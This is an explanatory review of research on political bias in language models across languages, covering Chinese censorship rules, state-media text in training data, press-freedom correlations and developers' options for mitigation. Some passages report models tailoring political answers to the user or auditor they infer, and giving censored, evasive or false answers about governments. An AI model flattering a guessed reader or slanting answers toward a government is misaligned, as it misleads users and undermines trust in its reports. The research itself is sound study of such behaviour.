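*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes China's main regulation on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not harm the nation's image. Those that could influence public opinion need a security assessment before release, and the internet regulator audits how models respond to sensitive questions. The regulation also covers the lawfulness of training data. According to the regulator, the company BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources during a 2025 enforcement campaign. Rules can therefore affect both the text a Chinese developer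 collects and the answers it allows its model to give.

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, while the American models refused no more than 2.8%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter, even with refusals excluded. Some left out the main point, such as an answer about internet censorship that stated only that the government manages the internet according to law. Others were false, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese weapons scientist.

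Several details suggest that rules, as well as training text, shaped these results. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger. That gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model tested that came out before the regulation took effect, refused least. Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves the regulation caused the refusals, and ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its behavior.

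#### Refusals, omissions and framing

Refusals are weak evidence about training text, because a model trained only on official accounts of an event would repeat them rather than decline the question. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-Z1 answered 32 sensitive questions accurately in English but refused the ones about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong when asked in Chinese. Its English answers show that it had learned the facts it didn't give in Chinese.

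Chinese models' refusals also fit censorship policy better than they fit training on favorable news. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes tests in which researchers changed only the country or the kind of activity in a request. Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China. They also refused more often when it involved mobilizing people, even for a peaceful activity in support of the government. Refusals of pro-government activities are more likely to come from a rule against organizing crowds than from training on favorable articles.

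Some filters operate outside the model. When Ko asked Qwen3 Max whether Taiwan is a country, the service returned an error, probably because a filter on the company's servers blocked the question.

Omissions are harder to interpret. A model may leave out a protest because its developer trained it to, or because censors removed most Chinese accounts of the protest before crawlers could collect them. Favorable framing is also ambiguous, but the training-text explanation predicts it. In the picture study, Chinese prompts led to more state-aligned framing but slightly fewer refusals (3.38%, compared with 4.87% in English), so refusals can't explain the language gap there.

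Chinese models may be shifting from refusing questions to answering them with official framing. Yang and colleagues found that state-aligned responses rose from 4.8% to 33.0% over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. The models also differed in size and design, so the trend may have several causes. Ozerov also finds that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse, and often endorse official positions instead. Measuring only refusals would make these models appear to have become more open.

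The distinction also helps explain why studies disagree about whether language or the developer's country matters more. Rules apply to particular companies, so their effects should differ mainly between developers, while the effects of training text should differ mainly between languages. Pan and Xu measured refusals and found that the developer's country mattered more. Lim and Röttger measured the stance of written texts and found that language mattered slightly more overall, most clearly on China issues. Guey and colleagues also measured stance and found the two about equally important.

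### Post-training in each language

A model may answer political questions differently in Chinese and English because its post-training differed between the two languages, even if the company set no rule about political answers. The company may have used many English examples of balanced political answers but few Chinese ones, or its Chinese and English raters may have disagreed about what a balanced answer is.

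Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven open models before and after post-training. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. In English, Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral before post-training but favored China by odds of about 18 to 1 afterward. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found that Qwen 2.5's internal activity on China-sensitive prompts changed sharply after post-training. The same comparison for a Llama 2 model showed no such difference.

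Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. Their figures for the effect of language are less clear. The table, converted here from log-odds, shows how much switching from English to Chinese multiplied the odds that a model would side with China. A value of 1 means no change, and 2 means the odds doubled.

| Model | Developer's country | Before post-training | After post-training |
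|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | United States | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 | United States | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Mistral | France | 1.8 | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 | China | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Baichuan 2 | China | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | China | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| GLM 4 | China | 2.2 | 1.3 |

With little or no post-training, all seven models already favored China more in Chinese than in English, which supports the idea that pretraining text contributes to the gap. But at that stage the gap was small in most of the models, and in the two American models most of the gap appeared only after post-training.

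After post-training, the shift varied so much between models that Bladon and Bent couldn't show that post-training generally increases it. The Mistral figures are especially uncertain because that model often put little probability on either permitted answer. The released "base" version of GLM 4 may also have had some post-training.

The test may miss attitudes that a model learned in pretraining, because a base model may not respond to a short multiple-choice question as a request for its opinion. Post-training could then make it express a preference it already had. Bladon and Bent acknowledge they can't rule this out. They also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang. They had Claude translate the incidents into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, which could have led the models toward an official point of view.

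### Why American models are better evidence

American companies don't have to make their models uphold socialist values, and they have no obvious reason to want more favorable answers about Beijing in Chinese than in English. If their models still answer more favorably in Chinese, the most likely causes are their Chinese training text and differences in post-training. In a Chinese model, the developer's rules are a third plausible cause that is hard to separate from the other two, so the small gaps between languages in American models are more informative than the large ones in Chinese models.

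These findings still don't prove that training text is responsible. The results for Llama 3 and Gemma 4 show that post-training can account for much of a gap, at least on one kind of question. American models may also apply foreign restrictions on their own. Fortune (2026) describes a report on ten commercial models, most of them American, by the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta. The American models sometimes behaved as though political restrictions from authoritarian countries applied to users elsewhere.

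A model might also adapt its answer to its likely reader. Ozerov told models that they were working inside a company in a particular country. Some answered the same question more favorably to China when that country was China than when it was the United States. A question in Simplified Chinese could similarly suggest that the user is in mainland China. Models were slightly more favorable to China in Simplified than in Traditional Chinese, which fits this explanation. But the difference could also come from training text, because mainland websites mostly use simplified characters.

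Even if training text causes the gap, copied official text may not be responsible. Chinese websites also contain sincere patriotic posts, commercial news written under censorship, and discussions from which moderators have deleted the criticism. None of the audits compares subjects on which newspapers and portals reprinted a lot of official text with subjects they barely covered.

Researchers could make that comparison with existing material. In CulturaX, the share of documents that match official wording varies widely by keyword. If copied official text drives the gap, American models should show a larger gap on subjects with high match rates, and that gap should already appear before post-training. The exception on Taiwan suggests that any relationship between match rates and the gap won't be simple.

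## Other countries, other topics and rival explanations

If state control of the media makes models more favorable to a government in its own language, the gap between languages should appear in many countries besides China and be largest where the government controls the media most tightly. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries, and the results fit the prediction closely. But models also answer differently across languages on subjects where propaganda is an unlikely cause, so the pattern could have other explanations.

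### The audit of 37 countries

Text in a language that many countries share comes from many governments, so the researchers chose countries where at least 70% of a language's speakers live. Mexico and Egypt, for example, wouldn't qualify because most speakers of Spanish and Arabic live elsewhere. Hendrix (2026) also describes this rule in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*.

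The companion page *Cross-National Audit* explains the method. Each model answers about 135 politically sensitive questions per country, once in English and once in the country's language. As in the repeated China audit, judge models compare translated pairs of answers. The score is the share of judgments that favor the answer to the local-language question, so 0.5 means no gap.

Waight and colleagues then compared these scores with the World Press Freedom Index, which gives lower scores to countries with less press freedom. They found that in countries with a less free press, models favored the government more when answering in the local language. In countries with the freest press, answers differed little between the languages, and in some cases the local-language answers were slightly less favorable.

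The pattern held in a repeat of the audit that used nine newer models and added China, for a total of 38 countries. The correlation between press freedom and the language gap was −0.89, so a straight line based on press freedom would account for about 79% of the variation in the gap between countries. The correlation measures how closely the countries follow that line, not how large the gap is.

Here too, the researchers dropped any question that a model refused in either language. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so DeepSeek's scores cover fewer and probably less sensitive questions. Refusals can't explain the whole pattern, because Good Authority shows it in GPT-5.5's results on their own.

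The results for free countries rule out the explanation that models describe every government more favorably in languages other than English, since the gap should then appear in all 38 countries. The Portuguese control in the study of US-China disputes was also evidence against this explanation, but it covered only one language.

### What a correlation across countries can't separate

Countries with little press freedom also tend to be less democratic and are often poorer, and some of their languages have little text on the web. AI companies may also put less work into those languages. With only 38 countries, it is hard to adjust for all these differences at once. Neighboring countries often share a political history, so they aren't fully independent cases.

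The gap could also come from the English answers, since foreign journalists and human rights groups write much of the English text about repressive governments. Suppose a model's answers about a free country score 6 out of 10 for favorability in both languages, while its answers about an unfree country score 6 in the local language and 4 in English. The audit would find a gap only for the unfree country, even though the model is equally favorable to both governments in the local languages. Researchers could check this by translating all the local-language answers into one language and comparing them across countries.

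Models' judgments can also vary with press freedom when no languages are being compared. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom in 180 countries with expert ratings. The models' ratings were disproportionately harsh for freer countries, and five of the six models rated their own developer's country relatively generously.

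Nor does the audit separate copied official text from missing criticism, since the press freedom index doesn't measure how often websites copy official articles.

Li and colleagues' counts of state media pages could help test whether official text itself affects the gap. If it does, the share of state media pages in a language should predict the gap better than press freedom alone does. Among countries with similarly restricted media, the gap should be larger where official text makes up more of the corpus. But the counts miss copies on other websites, so they would test the effect of copying only roughly.

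It would also help to ask about several countries in each language. If a model answering in Turkmen favors Norway's government as well as Turkmenistan's, the cause is probably how it handles Turkmen. If it favors only Turkmenistan's government, a better explanation is what it learned from text about that government. For China, the human test included questions on other subjects and found no gap on them, but the cross-national audit has no equivalent comparison.

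### Russian propaganda in chatbot answers

Favoring a government is different from repeating its propaganda, which recent chatbots seem to do fairly rarely. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026) reports an audit of five leading models. The audit system generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 responses, about three per question from each model.

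*Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026) measures how often models make arguments that match documented Kremlin narratives, present the Kremlin's perspective without corrective context, and cite known propaganda outlets. Even on questions about the narratives themselves, answers matched them less than 10% of the time, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When models presented the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time.

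Earlier audits suggested a bigger problem. In March 2025 the misinformation tracker NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. Greene and Shapiro think past work overstated the risk mainly because it used too few questions, and they also criticize the opaque way researchers chose them. With 30 questions and a true rate of 10%, chance could easily produce a measured rate from 3% to 20%. A larger sample reduces that uncertainty, but it doesn't correct the bias if researchers picked questions that were especially likely to produce propaganda.

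Chatbots also did well in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used 30 questions, written with NewsGuard, about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The AI summaries at the top of search results gave more reason for caution, though this varied by product. Chatbots still sometimes cite Russian sources. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that researchers found them citing an outlet under EU sanctions, and Greene and Shapiro found occasional citations of Pravda sites.

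These results weaken the claim that Kremlin propaganda dominates what the leading chatbots say. They don't conflict with the cross-national audit, because none of the three measures compares a model's answers across languages. An answer in Russian could be more favorable to the government than the English one without repeating any false story. Independent reporters have also covered Ukraine extensively, so models have plenty of text that contradicts the Kremlin. There may be much less text contradicting a less closely watched government, especially in its own language.

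### Prompt language and the developer's region

A wider comparison suggests that how positively a model describes political figures depends on both the language of the question and the model's origin. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant people in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model first described a person without being asked to judge them. In a new conversation, it then rated how positive its description was on a five-point scale. The researchers also labeled the people by the causes they supported or opposed, such as free markets or the European Union.

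The models' answers to Chinese prompts were relatively favorable to supporters of China and very negative about its opponents. Their answers to Russian prompts were relatively favorable to supporters of Russia and critical of the West. Both results fit the state media explanation. Answers to Arabic prompts, however, were relatively favorable to advocates of free markets, which official propaganda doesn't obviously explain. Answers in English, French and Spanish closely resembled one another.

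Differences between the developers' regions mostly matched the differences between languages. Chinese models, for example, were especially critical of people who opposed China. Buyl and colleagues explain that the two effects are hard to separate because a developer's location influences its training data, the languages its model supports and the rules for its answers. YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, so its training data may contain a larger share of Russian text than that of a model like Claude. The researchers also prompted each model only in the languages it officially supported, so the average for each language comes from a different set of models.

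The measure also combines two steps, writing a description and rating it. A model might write equally favorable descriptions in two languages but rate them differently. The audits by Waight and colleagues avoid this problem by having the same judges compare both answers.

A developer's country seems to matter less for general attitudes toward authority. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models for right-wing authoritarianism, a concept from psychology, and found that their country of origin didn't predict how authoritarian their answers were. This doesn't contradict the findings about China and Russia, because a model's answers can favor one government without favoring authoritarian rule in general.

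### Language effects on ordinary topics

Models' answers also vary between languages on subjects such as public transport and healthcare. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from five countries on 14 topics in 16 languages. Each model wrote ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten in response to a neutral request, on every topic in every language. One of the requests was for a news article about climate change that supported environmental policies.

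The researchers turned each passage into an embedding and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sides apart. They then used the classifier to score the neutral passages on a scale from −1 to +1, with the model's own two extremes at the ends. The average score is the "neutral point" for that combination. If it is closer to the supporting side in one language than in another, the model's supposedly neutral writing leans further that way in that language.

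The researchers estimated how much of the variation in these scores came from each source:

| Source of variation | Share of all variation | Share of systematic variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% | 12% |
| Differences among passages in the same combination | 88.0% | Excluded |

Language therefore mattered about five times as much as the choice of model, but both effects were small compared with the variation from one request to another. The 62% is a share of the 12% that followed a consistent pattern.

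No language had a strong lean across all topics. Language alone explained only 1% of all variation, and another 6.4% depended on the combination of language and topic. On public transport, for example, the Chinese texts were 1.2 points more favorable than the Portuguese texts, and they were more favorable in all 11 models, but the gap narrowed or reversed on most other topics. A general tendency to be more positive in Chinese wouldn't produce this result.

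The largest gap was on democracy, where neutral texts leaned furthest toward the case for democratic governance in Arabic and furthest against it in Japanese. The opposite would seem more likely if models simply absorbed the attitudes of undemocratic governments, since most Arabic state media pages in FineWeb2 come from controlled outlets and Japan is a democracy. But the prompts didn't ask about a particular government, and undemocratic governments often call their own systems democratic. Favorable writing about "democracy" might therefore come from a government's critics or from its official media.

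#### Four languages in one country

Switzerland is a good test because its government publishes official voting information in all four national languages. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models the official summaries for 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. The table shows how often each model voted the same way in every language, excluding refusals, and the languages in which it voted yes least and most often.

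| Model | Same vote in all languages | Lowest share of yes votes | Highest share of yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 46% (Italian and Romansh) | 48% (German and French) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 46% (French) | 50% (German and Italian) |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% (German) | 52% (French) |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% (German) | 17% (French) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% (German) | 60% (French) |
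| Command A | 77.1% | 40% (Italian) | 54% (Romansh) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 54% (French) | 94% (Italian) |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% (German) | 82% (Romansh) |

State propaganda is unlikely to explain why models answer differently across Switzerland's languages. Mistral's result for Romansh, which has only about 60,000 regular speakers, is uncertain because the model refused 42% of the questions in that language. Refusals don't create the same uncertainty about Llama's shift toward answering yes in Italian.

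GPT-5.4's consistency may partly come from memorized results. Its votes in German matched the real outcome 97.9% of the time, and a model that has memorized a result could give the same answer in any language. Barmettler found no significant drop for votes held after a model's release, but there were few such votes.

### Translation

If translation caused the language gap, retranslating the questions should change or remove it. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that scores people from left to right on economics and from libertarian to authoritarian on social issues. They gave it to five models in English, Spanish and French, using the official versions and then new machine translations from English.

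The new Spanish translation worded 55 of the 62 statements differently. The official versions had produced 13 differences between languages that didn't depend on a few questions, and 12 of these kept their direction and were just as robust in the new translations. Translation affected some individual results, but it didn't cause the broad pattern.

*Clash of Languages* provides a less direct check. Amayuelas and colleagues used only one translation of their prompts, so they can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of the words chosen, but they compared near-synonyms within each language, such as "regarding" and "concerning". Switching between near-synonyms moved the neutral point by 0.163 on the study's scale, while changing the language moved it by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085. A different translation would have to move the neutral point considerably more than a change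 of synonym does to account for the whole language effect.

Random translation errors couldn't produce the close relationship with press freedom in the cross-national audit either, because they would add noise and weaken it. Translation could explain the pattern only if it made governments look better mainly in the languages of countries with little press freedom. That might happen if translation software handles some of those languages badly and drops or softens criticism. Comparing a sample of the translated questions and answers with human translations would show whether this happens.

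### Unstable questionnaires

Some differences between models' answers in different languages may come from the kind of test used. If so, those differences should change when researchers ask the same models about politics in another way.

Barmettler's Swiss results fit this prediction. He gave 66 models a questionnaire written for voters and candidates, and their answers agreed most with left-wing parties. On actual referendums, the eight models in the table agreed most with parties in the center. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its referendum votes. In German, Grok and Mistral also rejected most proposals, whether progressive or conservative, so part of what looks like a political position could be a tendency to reject any change.

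Model rankings also change with the language of the test. In the Political Compass tests by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, switching from English to Spanish or French reversed four or five of the ten pairwise rankings on each scale, although some of the models were almost tied. In French, GPT-3.5 moved 4.8 points to the right on economics compared with English, while GPT-5.2 moved 1.7 points to the left. By contrast, Weeber and colleagues found very few differences across five Western languages using voting-advice statements.

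In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) created 300 configurations of the Political Compass by varying the instruction wording, answer format, option order and other details. They tested eight models in 14 languages and found that instructions, language and answer format all significantly affected the scores. A score near the center can also be misleading. Random answers average out there, so a weak model may look moderate in a language it handles poorly.

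This is a serious problem for studies that use a single questionnaire, but less so for the cross-national audit, which compares two answers to each open question and so doesn't depend on a fixed political scale. Unstable answers would push the audit's scores toward 0.5, but wouldn't make them vary with press freedom. The choice of questions could still bias the result if the researchers happened to pick sensitive subjects on which criticism in English is unusually strong. The China audits addressed this by using real user prompts, but those covered only a few countries.

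### Wider culture

People who speak different languages often have different values, and models could learn those values from ordinary books, forums and news. In that case, a model's answers in each language should resemble the opinions of its speakers on many subjects, including ones that governments don't try to influence.

The evidence for this is mixed. Haslett and colleagues found that asking in Chinese, telling a model it was from China and using a Chinese model each made answers to values surveys somewhat less American. But when Amayuelas and colleagues compared their neutral points with the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, they found no significant match on any of 11 topics. The test covered only 16 languages, so it could have missed a real relationship. They also found that languages with similar results, such as Spanish and Russian, often belonged to different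 cultural regions.

Swiss voters in French-speaking and German-speaking areas often disagree, but the differences between the models' French and German answers didn't follow the differences between voters. The test was too small to rule out a modest relationship.

Models seem to reproduce local values poorly even when told where a user lives. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, on behalf of users from ten countries. On a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. The exception was Japan, where the models treated users as more collectivist than the surveys suggest.

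A narrower cultural explanation could still fit the cross-national audit: people in some unfree countries may sincerely support their governments and write favorably about them. If that explains the gap, surveys of public trust in government should predict it as well as press freedom does. This would be hard to test, because people under repressive governments may not answer such surveys honestly, and official media can help create the support that the surveys measure.

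### The reader a model infers

Ozerov's results on China already suggested that models may adapt their answers to the likely reader. If the language of a question mainly tells a model who is asking, then asking in English and stating the user's nationality should have much the same effect as asking in the user's language.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, show that models' political answers can depend strongly on who the user claims to be. They asked six models questions from American opinion surveys. Without any information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of 500 partisan questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14% and 43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less.

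The models apparently guessed who was asking even when the user wasn't identified. On a smaller set of questions, they predicted 75% of the time that the user wanted the answer Democrats prefer. When asked who the user probably was, they usually named a researcher, pollster or academic. These self-reports may not describe how the models actually chose their answers. But if the format of a survey question can suggest who is asking, writing the question in Vietnamese can too.

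Jeripity Venkata's study directly separates the effect of language from that of nationality. Some prompts stated the user's country in English, and others stated it in the user's own language. All three models responded strongly to the stated country. With the country stated, the language of the prompt made little further difference. It moved Claude's advice 0.14 points toward collectivism and Gemini's 0.14 points toward individualism, and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4. The study covered personal advice, so the results might differ for questions about governments.

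Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe an earlier test with a different result, in which changing the prompt language moved models' Political Compass scores about two and a half times as far as assigning the models a nationality. But that test told the model to take on a nationality rather than telling it the user's nationality.

The results for free countries count against the simplest version of this explanation. If models favored every reader's government, they should also praise Norway's more in Norwegian. To fit the results, models would have to predict that readers in unfree countries especially want favorable answers, perhaps because text from those countries often agrees with the government. Official text could then influence the answer by training the model to predict what those readers expect. Researchers could test this by repeating the cross-national audit in English, with and without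 a sentence stating that the user lives in the country concerned.

### Post-training

Companies probably use different amounts and kinds of post-training in different languages. If these differences caused the gap, the gap should vary between companies and be much smaller, or absent, in base models.

Several results fit this explanation. On the same Swiss ballots, GPT-5.4 was almost perfectly consistent across languages, while Mistral changed its vote in at least one language on half of them. On personal advice, the user's language shifted Claude's and Gemini's answers in opposite directions. Bladon and Bent's earlier comparison found that most of the gap in two American models appeared only after post-training.

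The broad pattern in *Clash of Languages* is harder to explain this way, because models from nine developers shared it. When Amayuelas and colleagues used the average of ten models to predict the eleventh, the correlation was 0.61, or about 0.9 after correcting for random variation between passages. Similar web text in pretraining would explain this agreement, but so might the identical translated prompts given to all the models, or similar post-training methods and data across companies.

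Weak post-training in a language can't by itself explain why a model's answers favor a government, because it doesn't introduce the favorable slant. But it could leave more of the base model's tendencies in place, especially in languages such as Turkmen that companies may largely neglect.

Models can also make more errors outside English because they handle other languages less well, even without any influence from official text. Greene and Shapiro, working with partners at the University of Pennsylvania, tested models on voter eligibility and on when, where and how to vote in the 2026 US election. Every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English.

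The most useful test would be to run the cross-national audit on open models before and after post-training. If press freedom already predicts the gap in the base models, post-training can't be its only cause. If the relationship appears only after post-training, the explanation based on pretraining text becomes much weaker. This test would need prompts that reliably get base models to describe a government in dozens of languages.

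## What developers can change and what each change costs

AI companies could reduce the influence of official text without first knowing how much of the language gap it causes. They can change which pages they train on, how often they repeat each page, how they post-train the model and which documents it searches before answering. The benefits are mostly inferred, because Waight and colleagues trained a model on additional official text but did not train one without official text. Their only advice, which Hendrix quotes, is that developers pay closer attention to what ends up in training data across languages.

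### Blocking state media domains

The simplest change is to drop every page whose address is on a list of state media sites. Corpus builders already use blocklists for other subjects, so this takes little work beyond compiling the list. It suits networks such as Pravda, which publish on domains that researchers can identify.

Blocking government and news domains works badly for Chinese official text because most copies are on other sites. Blocking every known government and news domain would leave about 2.7 million of the 3.1 million CulturaX documents that match official articles. It would also remove a lot of harmless text, since most of the corpus's Chinese government pages match no known official article.

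Small languages would lose the most from blocking state-controlled outlets. Based on the figures Li and colleagues give for FineWeb2, it would remove about 10% of all Uyghur pages and 5% of Turkmen pages. The share of news writing lost would be larger, because those percentages also count pages such as shops and forums. A list that blocked all state media, including independent public broadcasters, would also remove more than 6% of the pages in Māori and Scottish Gaelic. This would have no benefit, because all the state media in those two languages comes from such broadcasters.

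### Matching known official texts

A filter that compares wording can find copies on any website. Deleting every match found by the CulturaX audit's method would remove only 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but up to 24% of those on subjects such as party plenums. The deleted pages would include some that are the main record of what a meeting decided, and critical essays that quote official text at length.

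Raising the similarity threshold would keep more of those essays but also let more copies through. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, the filter would keep a 400-word essay that quotes 84 words of a script, but also a 2,000-word page that contains an entire 400-word script.

Matching also requires a reference collection of official articles. The Chinese audit used almost 730,000. A developer would need a similar collection for each language and would have to keep adding new articles.

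A developer could add a line naming a match's source instead of deleting the match. Brandon Stewart, one of the *Nature* paper's researchers, told Princeton SPIA that language models "separate the message from the messenger". A label might help a model learn that a government made a claim without learning the claim as fact. The *Nature* researchers didn't test this, and a model could still pick up the favorable tone.

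Even if matching found every copied official article, deleting them all probably wouldn't close the language gap. Ordinary Chinese web text also made Llama 2 more favorable to the government, though less so than scripted articles did. Deleting official articles also can't restore criticism that censors removed before the crawl.

### Limiting the weight of copies

Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine learning specialist at Esade Business School in Barcelona, suggests that developers could avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, Associated Press). He cites no test of this suggestion.

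With such a limit, nobody has to decide which texts are propaganda. A developer could give every cluster of near-duplicates the same weight, whether it contains an official script, a company's press release or a news agency report. This sacrifices some quality, because moderately copied pages are often better than average, and repeating them generally improved benchmark scores in the FineWeb2 experiments. As a compromise, developers could give extra weight to pages that stay online for years but not to pages that appear on many sites at once.

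Limiting the weight of clusters affects only the copies that deduplication recognizes, so it would miss excerpts and rewritten versions. The 3.1 million matches in CulturaX remained after deduplication, so the limit might not change their share much. It would matter more for a developer that repeats documents according to how many copies they have.

### Adding independent text in the same language

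A developer can also leave the official text in place and add other accounts of the same events. This preserves what a government said, but the developer has to add far more documents than deletion would remove. If 24 of 100 documents on a subject match official wording, deleting 14 of those 24 lowers the official share to about 12%. The developer would need to add 100 independent documents to reach the same share.

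English journalism is a poor substitute for independent text in the same language as the copied official text. Even in the larger model that Gaber and colleagues tested, matching one document in one language took about 17 in the other. Machine translation could supply more text, but it would carry over the subjects and assumptions of the English originals.

Independent publishers have also been withdrawing from web crawls, so developers may have to pay them for access. Public broadcasters are one of the remaining free sources. Among state media pages, 97% of those in Hausa and 92.5% of those in Swahili come from outlets labeled independent, probably largely through foreign broadcasters' local services. A developer that blocked all state media would remove the independent text it needed most in these languages.

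No one has measured how much added journalism would change a model's answers about a government. The closest evidence is the experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems changed the models' choices. But those documents closely matched the test situations, which ordinary news about a country wouldn't do.

### Training for consistent answers

Post-training can affect an answer no matter where in the training data it came from, and it costs much less than repeating pretraining. But the political tests that leading developers have published mostly concern the United States.

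Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to reward political even-handedness. Anthropic also gives Claude written instructions on even-handedness at the start of each conversation in its app. To test the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair approached a topic from opposing political sides. A grader model checked whether both answers showed similar depth and engagement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick.

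The 94% result and the evidence of Chinese state media in training data can both be true, although Fortune contrasts them. Anthropic's test focused on American politics and didn't assess international contexts. It also compared responses to paired requests from opposing sides, so a model could help both sides equally well and still lean toward a government when someone asks a neutral question about it.

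Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses the same test but reports no political results by language. Anthropic already tests other behavior in several languages, including how Claude responds to people at risk of self-harm, so it has some of what it needs to run a multilingual political test.

OpenAI also began its political bias evaluation with American English. It reports that the main types of bias were consistent across regions in early results, and takes this as a sign that its method works globally. But a model can show the same types of bias everywhere and still show much more of one type in Chinese than in English.

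Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, from July 2026, is the broadest published comparison of languages, though it isn't specifically about politics. It covers 309,815 conversations in 20 languages in which users asked Claude for advice or gave it other subjective tasks. A Claude-based tool recorded which of 339 values each response expressed. The researchers reduced these to four scales and adjusted for the topic, the task and the values the user expressed. Claude showed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. Two people who asked about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore get different impressions of its quality.

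A warmer manner might also make answers about a government sound more favorable, even if official text had no influence. Warmth probably doesn't explain the whole pattern across countries, because Russia has little press freedom and Claude's Russian answers leaned toward rigor.

Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data. If so, post-training would be least effective in languages where official outlets supply the largest share of the text. Anthropic is also unsure how much of the variation is desirable, since conversational norms differ between languages.

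#### Consistency and accuracy

A company that wants consistent answers across languages has to choose a standard, and the obvious choice, English, has problems of its own. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that major models were significantly less likely to criticize governments that restrict free expression. According to Tang, the Board asked its questions in English, as a user in Australia. Claude agreed to write a pamphlet criticizing Donald Trump or King Charles III but refused to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. If Claude were trained to answer in Thai exactly as it does in English, it would still refuse to write the pamphlet about Thailand's king.

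A model can also favor a government consistently across languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro had only a small gap between its Chinese and English answers about China because it praised the government in both. Developers therefore need to check answers against evidence as well as against each other, which requires people who know the country and read its language.

### Testing each language before release

Testing shows a developer where the other changes are needed, though it doesn't remove any official text. Lim and Röttger call for measurements specific to each language and context, because the effect of language varied with the subject. A good score on American politics in English is therefore weak evidence of how a model will answer questions about Xinjiang in Chinese.

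Such tests should be cheap for a large company to run. The audit by Waight and colleagues used about 135 questions per country. Asking them in two languages for the 37 countries in the original audit would mean collecting about 10,000 answers per model, then translating and judging them. Anthropic's study of Claude's values examined about 30 times that number of conversations.

Human review is the expensive part of an audit. Reviewers have to write questions that matter in each country, check the translations, and decide whether a difference between answers in two languages reflects bias or good local knowledge. Developers would also need to report refusals separately, because leaving them out can make a model that often refuses look balanced. They should also test the product with web search on, since search can change the answer.

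### Why cleaning the corpus doesn't fix search

Many chatbots search for documents before answering and add what they find to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. These documents may come from websites that the developer excluded from training, or may have been published after training ended. A model trained on a corpus with no copied official text can therefore still repeat such text from the documents it retrieves.

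Li and colleagues tested how state media affects such a system. They used 720 questions about which country a disputed territory belongs to, covering 251 territories, with versions of each question in the languages of the countries involved. They tested four models from 2024 or earlier: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each question, the system retrieved the state media articles whose embeddings were most similar to the question's.

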